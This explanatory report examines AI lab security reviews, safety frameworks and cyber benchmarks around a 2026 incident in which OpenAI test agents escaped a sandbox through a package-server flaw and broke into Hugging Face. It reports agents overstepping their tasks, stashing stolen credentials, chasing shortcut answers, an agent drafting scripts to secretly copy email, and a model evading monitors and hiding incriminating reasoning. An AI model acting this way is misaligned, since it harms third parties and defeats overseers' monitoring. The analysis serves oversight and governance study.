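# Security reviews at AI labs and the warnings that came before AI-driven cyberattacks

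## What a security review at an AI lab covers

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few others. They test how well their models can attack computer systems, decide what to do if a result is worrying, watch for customers who use the models for attacks, and investigate incidents. In July 2026, during one of these tests, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The testing had continued after two warnings. OpenAI later wrote in its technical report on the incident that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity in the test environment two weeks before the break-in. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two employees had emailed executives months earlier about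 poor monitoring of models under test.

Sabin (2026) noted in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. One imagined test can illustrate most of the terms a reader needs to understand how people can see a sign of trouble and carry on.

### An imagined test run

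Suppose a lab wants to know whether its new model can break into software. A language model by itself only produces text, so engineers connect it to a command line and a browser. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next one, for hours if necessary. A model that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps is called an *agent*. In this test, the agent gets a copy of an old file-sharing program that contains a flaw. It has to find the flaw and write an *exploit*, a working method of using the flaw to gain access or control. To prove that the exploit works, the agent has to produce a secret string that the engineers hid where the exploit would give it access.

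The lab runs the agent away from the office network in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment that should have no route to other systems. But the agent needs ordinary software packages to do its work, so instead of giving it internet access, the lab keeps copies of the packages on an internal server that the sandbox can reach. To fetch anything from the server, the agent needs a *credential* (a password, key or token that grants access), and for convenience the lab has issued the same one to every agent. If the server has a *zero-day*, a flaw that its maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, then the sandbox has a way out that nobody on the staff knows about.

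If a customer asked the finished product to do the test task, a *classifier* would probably block the request. A classifier is a separate model that labels requests or outputs as dangerous or not. It is one kind of *safeguard*, which is any measure that prevents or limits harm from a model, including training, access limits and monitoring. The lab switches the classifier off for the test.

OpenAI runs ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, without its production classifiers in order to estimate the most that a model can do. The reason seems sound as far as it goes. With the classifiers on, a low score could mean either a weak model or a good filter, and the lab wouldn't know what could happen if someone got round the filter. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, emphasizes the removal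 of safeguards. The state alleges that the company "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while experimenting with its models and training them.

Measuring a model's raw skill is a reason to switch off classifiers, but OpenAI's test setup also lacked other safeguards. The models that broke into Hugging Face ran without the system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that the company's products use, and without "auto-review", in which another model checks risky steps before the agent takes them. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product, can cut the agents' tendency to compromise systems outside their task to under one per cent of the baseline. The figure is the company's own, and "can" suggests a favourable case. Still, measuring raw skill may not have required OpenAI to leave out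 instructions to stay within bounds.

### Two reviews under one name

People use "security review" for two different jobs. A *capability review* uses test scores to assess how dangerous a model's abilities are before anyone uses or releases it. An *infrastructure review* assesses whether the lab's own systems, including test environments, are secure. It examines network settings, lists of who holds which credential, and the results of trying to break in or out.

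A lab can review a model's capabilities well and still fail to secure the infrastructure it tests the model on. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 test tasks. The reviewers properly compare that score with limits they set in advance and conclude that the planned safeguards are adequate for a model this capable. Meanwhile, the agent has moved on to a task that is impossible because someone copied a file incorrectly. It keeps trying, probes the package server, finds a zero-day vulnerability and reaches the internet. The capability report doesn't show this infrastructure failure because it didn't cover the package server.

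Unsolvable tasks do come up in real tests. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22 per cent of all the tasks, but 93 per cent of those its agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the test environment. An agent that keeps working on a task with no legitimate solution has a lot of time to try illegitimate ones.

The two reviews also depend on each other. If the imagined agent submits an answer it found on the internet, the lab records a successful exploit even though the agent only looked the answer up. OpenAI's agents were after this kind of shortcut. A lab with a leaky sandbox therefore can't fully trust its capability scores, although the escape is itself fairly strong evidence of skill. The strength a sandbox needs also depends on the model inside it. OpenAI wrote that its controls had balanced security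 against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. A sandbox that contained last year's model may be too weak for this year's, so a lab should repeat the infrastructure review when capability scores jump, even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

In *What went wrong*, Gold (2026) compared the situation with biology, where researchers work on dangerous viruses under strict rules against leaks, and wrote that no such rules exist for AI agents. The comparison helps show why both reviews are necessary, since a biologist has to know how dangerous a virus is and whether the lab can contain it. But it understates the difficulty of containing AI agents, because an agent can actively search for a way out and a virus can't.

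It is disputed how seriously OpenAI took infrastructure security before the summer of 2026. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters report, cites three unnamed people familiar with the company's practices who said it had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including sandboxes. They said employees often modified these tools for their own work, and nobody reliably tested the changes for security problems. OpenAI replied that it now reviews its internal tooling regularly, which does not contradict their account of the past.

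Reviews should be regular because a sandbox can become less secure without anyone making an obvious mistake. OpenAI observed that gaps arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. Reviewers should also question the sandbox's design. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the company LangGuard AI, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the sandboxed agents had not needed access to a caching proxy, a server that fetches and stores outside files. OpenAI says some of its workloads needed packages or browsing. Both may be right, so an infrastructure review should settle whether this particular test needed the connection or could have started with its packages already in place.

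### Misuse, unauthorised action and theft

*Misuse* means deliberately using a model to do harm, in this case to break into computer systems. The capability review should estimate how much the model would help someone do this. Classifiers and customer monitoring should then catch attempts. OpenAI says its standard customer deployments include systems that detect potentially dangerous cybersecurity tasks and block them before they reach the model. Even a perfect sandbox would not prevent misuse, because the customer uses the model through the product the lab sells.

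An *unauthorised action* is something an agent does outside its assigned task without being told to, such as entering a third party's systems. When this happens in an internal run, the lab has no malicious customer to ban, and its customer monitoring may not detect the action. An infrastructure review should find any route out of the lab's systems before an agent does. If the review misses one, the lab's next chance to catch the agent is by monitoring its own runs.

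Where an unauthorised action begins is less clear than the definition suggests. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026, in which an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. No email leaked and no system was harmed, but a lab would surely want to know about the scripts. The article explains a "loss-of-control incident" as one in which an AI system acts outside its rules, its goals or human oversight in a way that makes it hard for operators to stop, steer or reverse. This category is narrower, because an agent that oversteps its task but stops when an engineer tells it to has taken an unauthorised action without escaping control. Any count of incidents will therefore depend a good deal on which category it covers.

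The infrastructure review also covers *theft* from the lab, checking whether outsiders can get in. NDTV reports that in 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model, though the company said that the intruder reached only the Slack channels open to all staff. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee over the theft of thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China. That theft was by an insider, which shows why a review has to look at access inside the company as well as at the perimeter. Employees at OpenAI had complained that anyone who could open the company's main code store could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI answered that much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the main one does not contain the model weights, the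 numerical values that determine how a model behaves.

The same incident can fall under different parts of a security review at different labs. In July 2026, according to the security firm Hacktron AI, three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached the company's internal code. OpenAI's infrastructure review should prevent this kind of intrusion. For Anthropic, the incident falls under misuse monitoring, because customers used its model against another company's systems, although these customers reported what they found and OpenAI thanked them.

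### From test to investigation

On paper, the work runs in a fixed order. The lab tests the model before release. A safety body reviews the results and decides whether the model can be released and on what conditions. Engineers add the safeguards, and after release the lab monitors how customers use the model. When something goes wrong, an incident response team stops the activity, revokes credentials and tells the owners of any affected systems. Investigators then work out what happened and why.

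There is little public information about the decision stage. California cleared OpenAI's restructuring under a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by POLITICO. Outsiders can't tell from this requirement what evidence the committee sees or how it responds to a bad result.

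OpenAI's review of the breach illustrates the investigation stage. In a statement first published on 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. In an update eight days later, it named CrowdStrike, a security company, to check the account of what the models had done on the networks, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to assess the models' behaviour. Ideally, the findings lead to new tests at the start of the chain, and in this case at least one did. OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how prone a model is to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The original exercise had measured only whether the model could write the exploit.

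The weakness of the order is its assumption that the danger begins at release. Labs test a model first, add most of the safeguards later, and start monitoring after that, so an agent that breaks out during a test does so before most of the protection is in place. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a check at the point of release would not have stopped it.

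Monitoring had the same gap. OpenAI already used *chain-of-thought monitoring*, the automated reading of a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, but by its own account it had focused on employees' use of coding agents and much less on research runs. After the attack, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers thought important. It has since set a goal of monitoring every workload in which a model has tools. Until a lab does that, the sandbox provides most of the protection during a test, so the infrastructure review matters far more than its background role suggests.

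### The forms a warning takes

A warning can reach a lab as an automated alert, a test result, an employee's message or an outsider's report, and people have to interpret each kind differently.

Alerts come quickly but contain little information about causes. On 19 July 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity around the accounts and permissions of an internal server. OpenAI wrote that nothing connected this activity with Hugging Face at the time, and investigators didn't find evidence of a link until the next day. After an alert like this, the person on call has to work out whether the cause is something like a misconfigured script or an agent escaping its environment.

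The lab knows far more about the circumstances of a test result, because it set up the test. But it is hard to judge whether the behaviour will carry over to other settings. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received a warning that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident, after models showed in earlier tests that they could escape their environments. This account is second-hand, but if it is right, the earlier tests had already shown that models could escape, so it took much less judgement to see their relevance to the next test.

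Employees can warn about things that have not happened yet, but alerts cannot. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo arguing that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members after that year's hack, according to three people cited in a Reuters report carried by NDTV. A memo like this includes the writer's interpretation of the risk, but because it is an opinion, a manager with a release date to meet can disagree with it more comfortably than with a server log.

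When an outsider reports an incident, the harm has usually already happened, and the outsider knows only what happened on its own side. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files that OpenAI's own agents had stashed on an outside account.

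## Published rules on which test results should stop a release

Before a lab runs its tests, it should decide which results would worry it, because a bad score is easy to explain away when a release date is near. Frontier developers publish these decisions in safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities a company tests for and set *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which the company says it will require stronger safeguards. The frameworks also describe who judges whether a model has reached a threshold and who can hold the model back. A framework is good evidence of what a company promised, but not of whether the company did it.

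OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the framework that matters most for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI drew on other companies' documents when it wrote the second version, dated 15 April 2025. Meta's framework influenced OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track, and OpenAI's practice of writing separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards parallels Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

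The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was probably still in force in mid-November 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, said the company would "evolve" the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described a rewrite as already in progress. But OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

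OpenAI wrote the framework to address severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less harm than that. But the thresholds are based on what a model can do, so a model can cross one without having harmed anyone.

### What High and Critical mean

The framework sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The table gives both thresholds for cybersecurity. A "hardened" target is one that its owners have protected well, and a misaligned model is one that acts against the intentions of the people running it.

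| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | With tools but no human help, it can develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems"; or it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal" |
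| Type of danger | Many more attacks of kinds that already exist | A new kind of threat with no ready precedent |
| Required before outside release | Safeguards against misuse that meet OpenAI's High standard | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Required inside the company | Security controls that meet the High standard, and safeguards against a misaligned model for "large-scale internal deployment" | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

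The definitions contain no numbers, so somebody has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a target "reasonably hardened". OpenAI sets score limits for its automated tests in advance, but a score above the limit only indicates that a model may have reached the threshold. The company makes the final determination through what it calls a holistic judgment, based on all the available evidence.

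Cybersecurity is the only one of the three areas in which a High rating triggers safeguards against a misaligned model inside the company. OpenAI's reason was that if a model could carry out long attacks without direction and get past sandboxes or monitoring, the company might be unable to track any other risk. OpenAI described this danger publicly 15 months before its agents broke out of a test environment.

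The company also promised detailed security controls for models rated High, including isolating workloads, limiting each person's access to what the job requires, and monitoring security logs around the clock. It promised a formal process for authorising, documenting, testing and approving every change to its systems before the change takes effect. The untested changes to internal tools that people described to Reuters appear to conflict with that promise. If their account covers the months after February 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as High, the company broke a published promise.

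OpenAI's promises on model safeguards are harder to check because the standard is so loose. The company lists several claims it could make about a misaligned model: that it can't act autonomously, that it has good values, that it follows instructions, that monitors would catch it, or that its environment leaves it no way to do harm. OpenAI has to establish at least one of these claims for each known route to severe harm. But its lists of suitable safeguards and tests are only "illustrative", and it doesn't say how confident it has to be. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman welcomed the new version's attention to misaligned models inside the company. But he thought the document "isn't much of a commitment" without a stated level of assurance, and the cyber threshold was among those that worried him most.

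### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, examines the evidence first. Staff run the automated tests on a model and send the group a report on its capabilities. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper work, such as having outside experts try to draw out the dangerous ability. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews a second report, on the safeguards. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes.

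OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot stop a release by itself. The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership may accept whatever risk remains after the safeguards, and it may decide without the group's participation, so the group can't, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, so an adviser who opposed a launch would be opposing the person who decides whether to reappoint them.

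The board's Safety and Security Committee is the check on the chief executive. It can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But the framework doesn't require the committee to approve a launch, so the chief executive's decision stands if the committee takes no action.

OpenAI's leadership may also reduce the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area and weaker protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. The argument for this clause is that strict safeguards at one company achieve less when an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. However, each company could cite another's weaker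 safeguards to justify reducing its own, although the last condition should slow that decline.

### How OpenAI applied the rules to Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. It did so as a precaution, without proof that the model met the definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy new laws, says the company has treated models as having reached a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This seems sensible, since a skilled attacker may bring out abilities that the company's testers missed.

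At the High level, this caution causes relatively little disruption, because the company can release the model once it adds safeguards. It could be very disruptive at the Critical level, where the prescribed response is to halt development. OpenAI faced that problem in August with Astra, a model it later released as GPT-6 Astra.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical abilities. It cited expert assessments and several days of internal test results, but gave no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, and said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model.

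OpenAI published much more of its evidence on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which named Astra as the company's first Critical model. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model writes exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the training data might have included material from the test, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

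These results are strong evidence of zero-day discovery, but they don't quite match the definition. The first route to a Critical rating requires working exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and the published examples come from browser software and one operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published. If it didn't, it had to infer how Astra would perform on other systems, and it did so cautiously. That reflects well on the company's judgment, at least about capability.

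It is unclear who made the decision, because OpenAI writes "we" throughout both announcements and never mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the chief executive. Under the framework, the group should have reviewed a capabilities report and made a recommendation. It may well have done so, but outsiders can't tell from the announcements whether the group and the chief executive agreed.

It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development. After the Hugging Face breach, it stopped some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. Its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, stayed on hold until 28 August. But smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that the rule didn't yet apply on 7 August, when it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and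 that it had specified the necessary safeguards by the time it was sure. That defence fits the rule's wording, but it abandons the precaution OpenAI took with GPT-5.3-Codex, which was to treat a level it couldn't rule out as one the model had reached. Under that approach, development should have halted until OpenAI had specified the safeguards for the Critical level.

The framework contains no such standard. Its detailed examples of safeguards are for High models. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level first. OpenAI has described the protections it applied to Astra, but it hasn't published a general standard that anyone could have used to judge them beforehand. In effect, the company chose the safeguards and decided they were sufficient within the same few weeks.

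OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical and less than four weeks after its first warning. Only a small group of testers got access to the most advanced cyber functions, though the company planned to widen access for defensive work later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company warned its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Reaching the highest threshold therefore delayed the release and limited who could use certain functions, but most customers still got the model.

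The case for releasing Astra depended heavily on its behaviour in tests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found Astra much more likely to stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company considered high-risk, and used classifiers and monitoring as further protection.

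One of those layers had become weaker. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI said that these results came largely from tests in which people had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor.

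That is a fair reply, but it relies more on evidence of good behaviour and less on monitoring, and this evidence has limits too. A model may behave better when it recognises a test. On 9 September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the release, to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Because the framework allows one well-supported claim to cover a route to harm, a weaker monitor didn't have to stop the release.

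### Models that stay inside the lab

Rules about releases would not have stopped the unreleased prototype at Hugging Face, but OpenAI's framework also covers some internal models. It applies to agents that only employees use if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. It can also apply to an unfinished model if the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk during development. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

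It is unclear what this coverage required for the test that led to the breach. At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards against a misaligned model for "large-scale internal deployment", but it doesn't say how large that is or whether running agents through a set of test tasks counts as deployment. Hundreds of agents working for days could reasonably qualify, though a manager could just as easily decide that a test is research and that the requirement begins when employees use the model for their daily work.

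A more basic problem is that OpenAI runs the test before the safeguards it is supposed to trigger are in place. It also uses a version of the model that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds. The framework partly addresses this by requiring staff to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, but the test can go ahead before that work is done.

After retrospective testing, OpenAI said it believed that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them to the research runs.

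OpenAI has since added requirements that apply before release. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and of every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, which may help explain why it hadn't monitored everything before. Research runs that execute code written by a model must also use stronger sandboxes, and OpenAI says it designed its new network controls so that breaking into one service doesn't by itself open a path to the internet. New rules on alerts require staff to pause a suspicious run in some circumstances.

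Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it, a checkpoint similar to the one before release. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available inside the company. OpenAI now reads its framework as requiring safeguards for Astra even in internal deployment. However, a check before internal use still comes after much of the training and testing.

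OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed moving the check earlier still, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a detailed, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. The proposal addresses the weakness directly, because the developer would have to argue that the training itself was safe. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework that would turn the guidelines into rules.

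Reports from outside assessors could show whether OpenAI follows its framework's rules during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI signed agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Apollo will have access to some unreleased models, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

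### Frameworks that the law requires

Publishing a framework used to be voluntary, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires large developers to do it. The Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act calls for a safety and security framework and a public summary of it. OpenAI addresses both the California law and the EU code in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

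The legal document sets a lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It divides cyber ability into three tiers. The second closely follows the framework's definition of High, and the third is almost identical to its definition of Critical. OpenAI commits to reviewing the document at least once a year and to publishing any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these changes.

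The document's risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets round human oversight. The Hugging Face breach might fit that exception, since the agents escaped a sandbox, but the document doesn't specify which cases qualify. In a list of security measures, OpenAI also told regulators and the public that it ran its models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning limits on outgoing connections. The package server that its agents exploited was consistent with that wording, which allows some outgoing connections.

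The legal document also lacks the strictest rule in the Preparedness Framework, which is to halt development when a model reaches the third tier. Under the legal document, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and it may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

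## Controlled tests of a model's ability to attack computer systems

OpenAI's decision to rate a model High or Critical depends heavily on how people interpret the model's test results. In a controlled test, the tester gives a model a hacking task, fixes the conditions and counts how often it succeeds. Tasks range from small puzzles to attacks on whole simulated company networks. Developers run many of these tests themselves. Much of the published evidence from outside the companies comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government that tests some models before their release.

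### Puzzles and real flaws

In a *capture-the-flag* puzzle, the tester hides a string of characters, the flag, in a system with a weakness. The model has to find the weakness and use it to read the flag. Scoring is simple, since the model either submits the right string or doesn't. AISI has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, in skills such as cryptography, breaking into websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled form). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on expert-level tasks of 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

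Capture-the-flag puzzles don't stay useful as tests for long. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that OpenAI's score on them rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. Once the best models solve nearly every puzzle, the scores can't show how much better one model is than another. The puzzles also differ from ordinary software because someone designed each one to have a solution.

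Researchers have built tests from flaws that people found in real programs. *CyberGym* (2025) covers 1,507 of them and requires an agent to reproduce a known flaw by writing an input that triggers it. The best combination of model and software succeeded 22 per cent of the time, mostly where a short input was enough. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 was good enough at this task that researchers used it to produce triggering inputs for another benchmark. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, June 2026), a successor with 920 flaws from 139 open-source projects, tests a longer task in which the agent has to find the flaw, trigger it and write the repair.

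Triggering a flaw often only crashes a program, but an attacker usually wants control. ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running when its agents broke into Hugging Face, measures whether an agent can turn a crash into control. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 (the Chrome component that OpenAI also used in its tests of Astra) and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to write an exploit that reads a flag the agent could not otherwise reach.

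To pass a task, a model must capture the flag by exploiting the assigned flaw. A second AI agent acts as judge, reading the record of the run to decide whether the model used that flaw or an easier one. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but passed only 120 tasks, and Mythos Preview captured 226 and passed 157. Two of the researchers compared the decisions of two judges with their own reading of 58 runs. One judge agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56.

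The comparison between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is less certain than the totals make it look. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview experiments, gave the model some extra instructions, and used only the judge that had wrongly passed two exploits. Using that judge probably doesn't explain Mythos Preview's 37-task lead, but the extra instructions may have helped. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux tasks, which the researchers regard as the clearest sign of advanced skill, with 22 passes to Mythos Preview's 12.

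Those totals also come from targets with some standard defences turned off. When Wang and colleagues turned the defences on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview went from 157 successes to 45 and GPT-5.5 from 120 to 21. The defences stopped most of the attacks that had worked in May 2026. This is not very reassuring, though, because the two best models still completed some tasks when nearly all the weaker ones completed none.

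### Simulated networks

A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network in which an attacker must complete a chain of steps, so a model that fails at one step doesn't finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The model starts with access to a small, undefended company network.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second. AISI's first account reported that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported 3 of 10. By then AISI had also tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in development), which finished The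 Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike in The Last Ones, nobody planted a route for the attacker to find. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

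Two models solved AISI's hardened cyber range, according to results AISI published on 1 December. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI told the agents only what to obtain. The agents formed hypotheses about the services protecting it, ran experiments and built tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on any earlier range.

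A mistake in a router's configuration let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though without login credentials, so the results provide little evidence of how well they can break in from outside. AISI plans to correct the mistake and test both starting positions. Even so, the models' planned head start on The Last Ones, a network with far weaker protection, was at least as large.

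Results on real products are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests that included attacks on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the top tier, "Elite". This seems slightly at odds with OpenAI's report of working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, although the targets may have been different.

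### What ten runs can establish

Chance plays a large part in ten attempts, so Mythos Preview's rise from 3 successes in April to 6 in May does not show that it had become twice as good. If a model's true success rate is *p* and its attempts are independent, the probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* attempts is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed.

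This formula gives both ends of an exact 95 per cent interval for 3 successes out of 10. The lower end is the success rate at which a model would have a 2.5 per cent chance of 3 or more successes, and the upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5 per cent chance of 3 or fewer. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

| Range and model | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
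|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 (May figure) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

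The intervals for the two checkpoints on The Last Ones overlap from 26 to 65 per cent. If the checkpoints were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, one checkpoint or the other would get six or more of them about 37 per cent of the time. The newer checkpoint was probably better, since it also finished Cooling Tower, but these runs can't show by how much.

The success rate rose from zero to 100% with GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in all 12 runs. A model that succeeded half the time would have less than one chance in 4,000 of doing that, so even a dozen runs show that Astra can do this task reliably.

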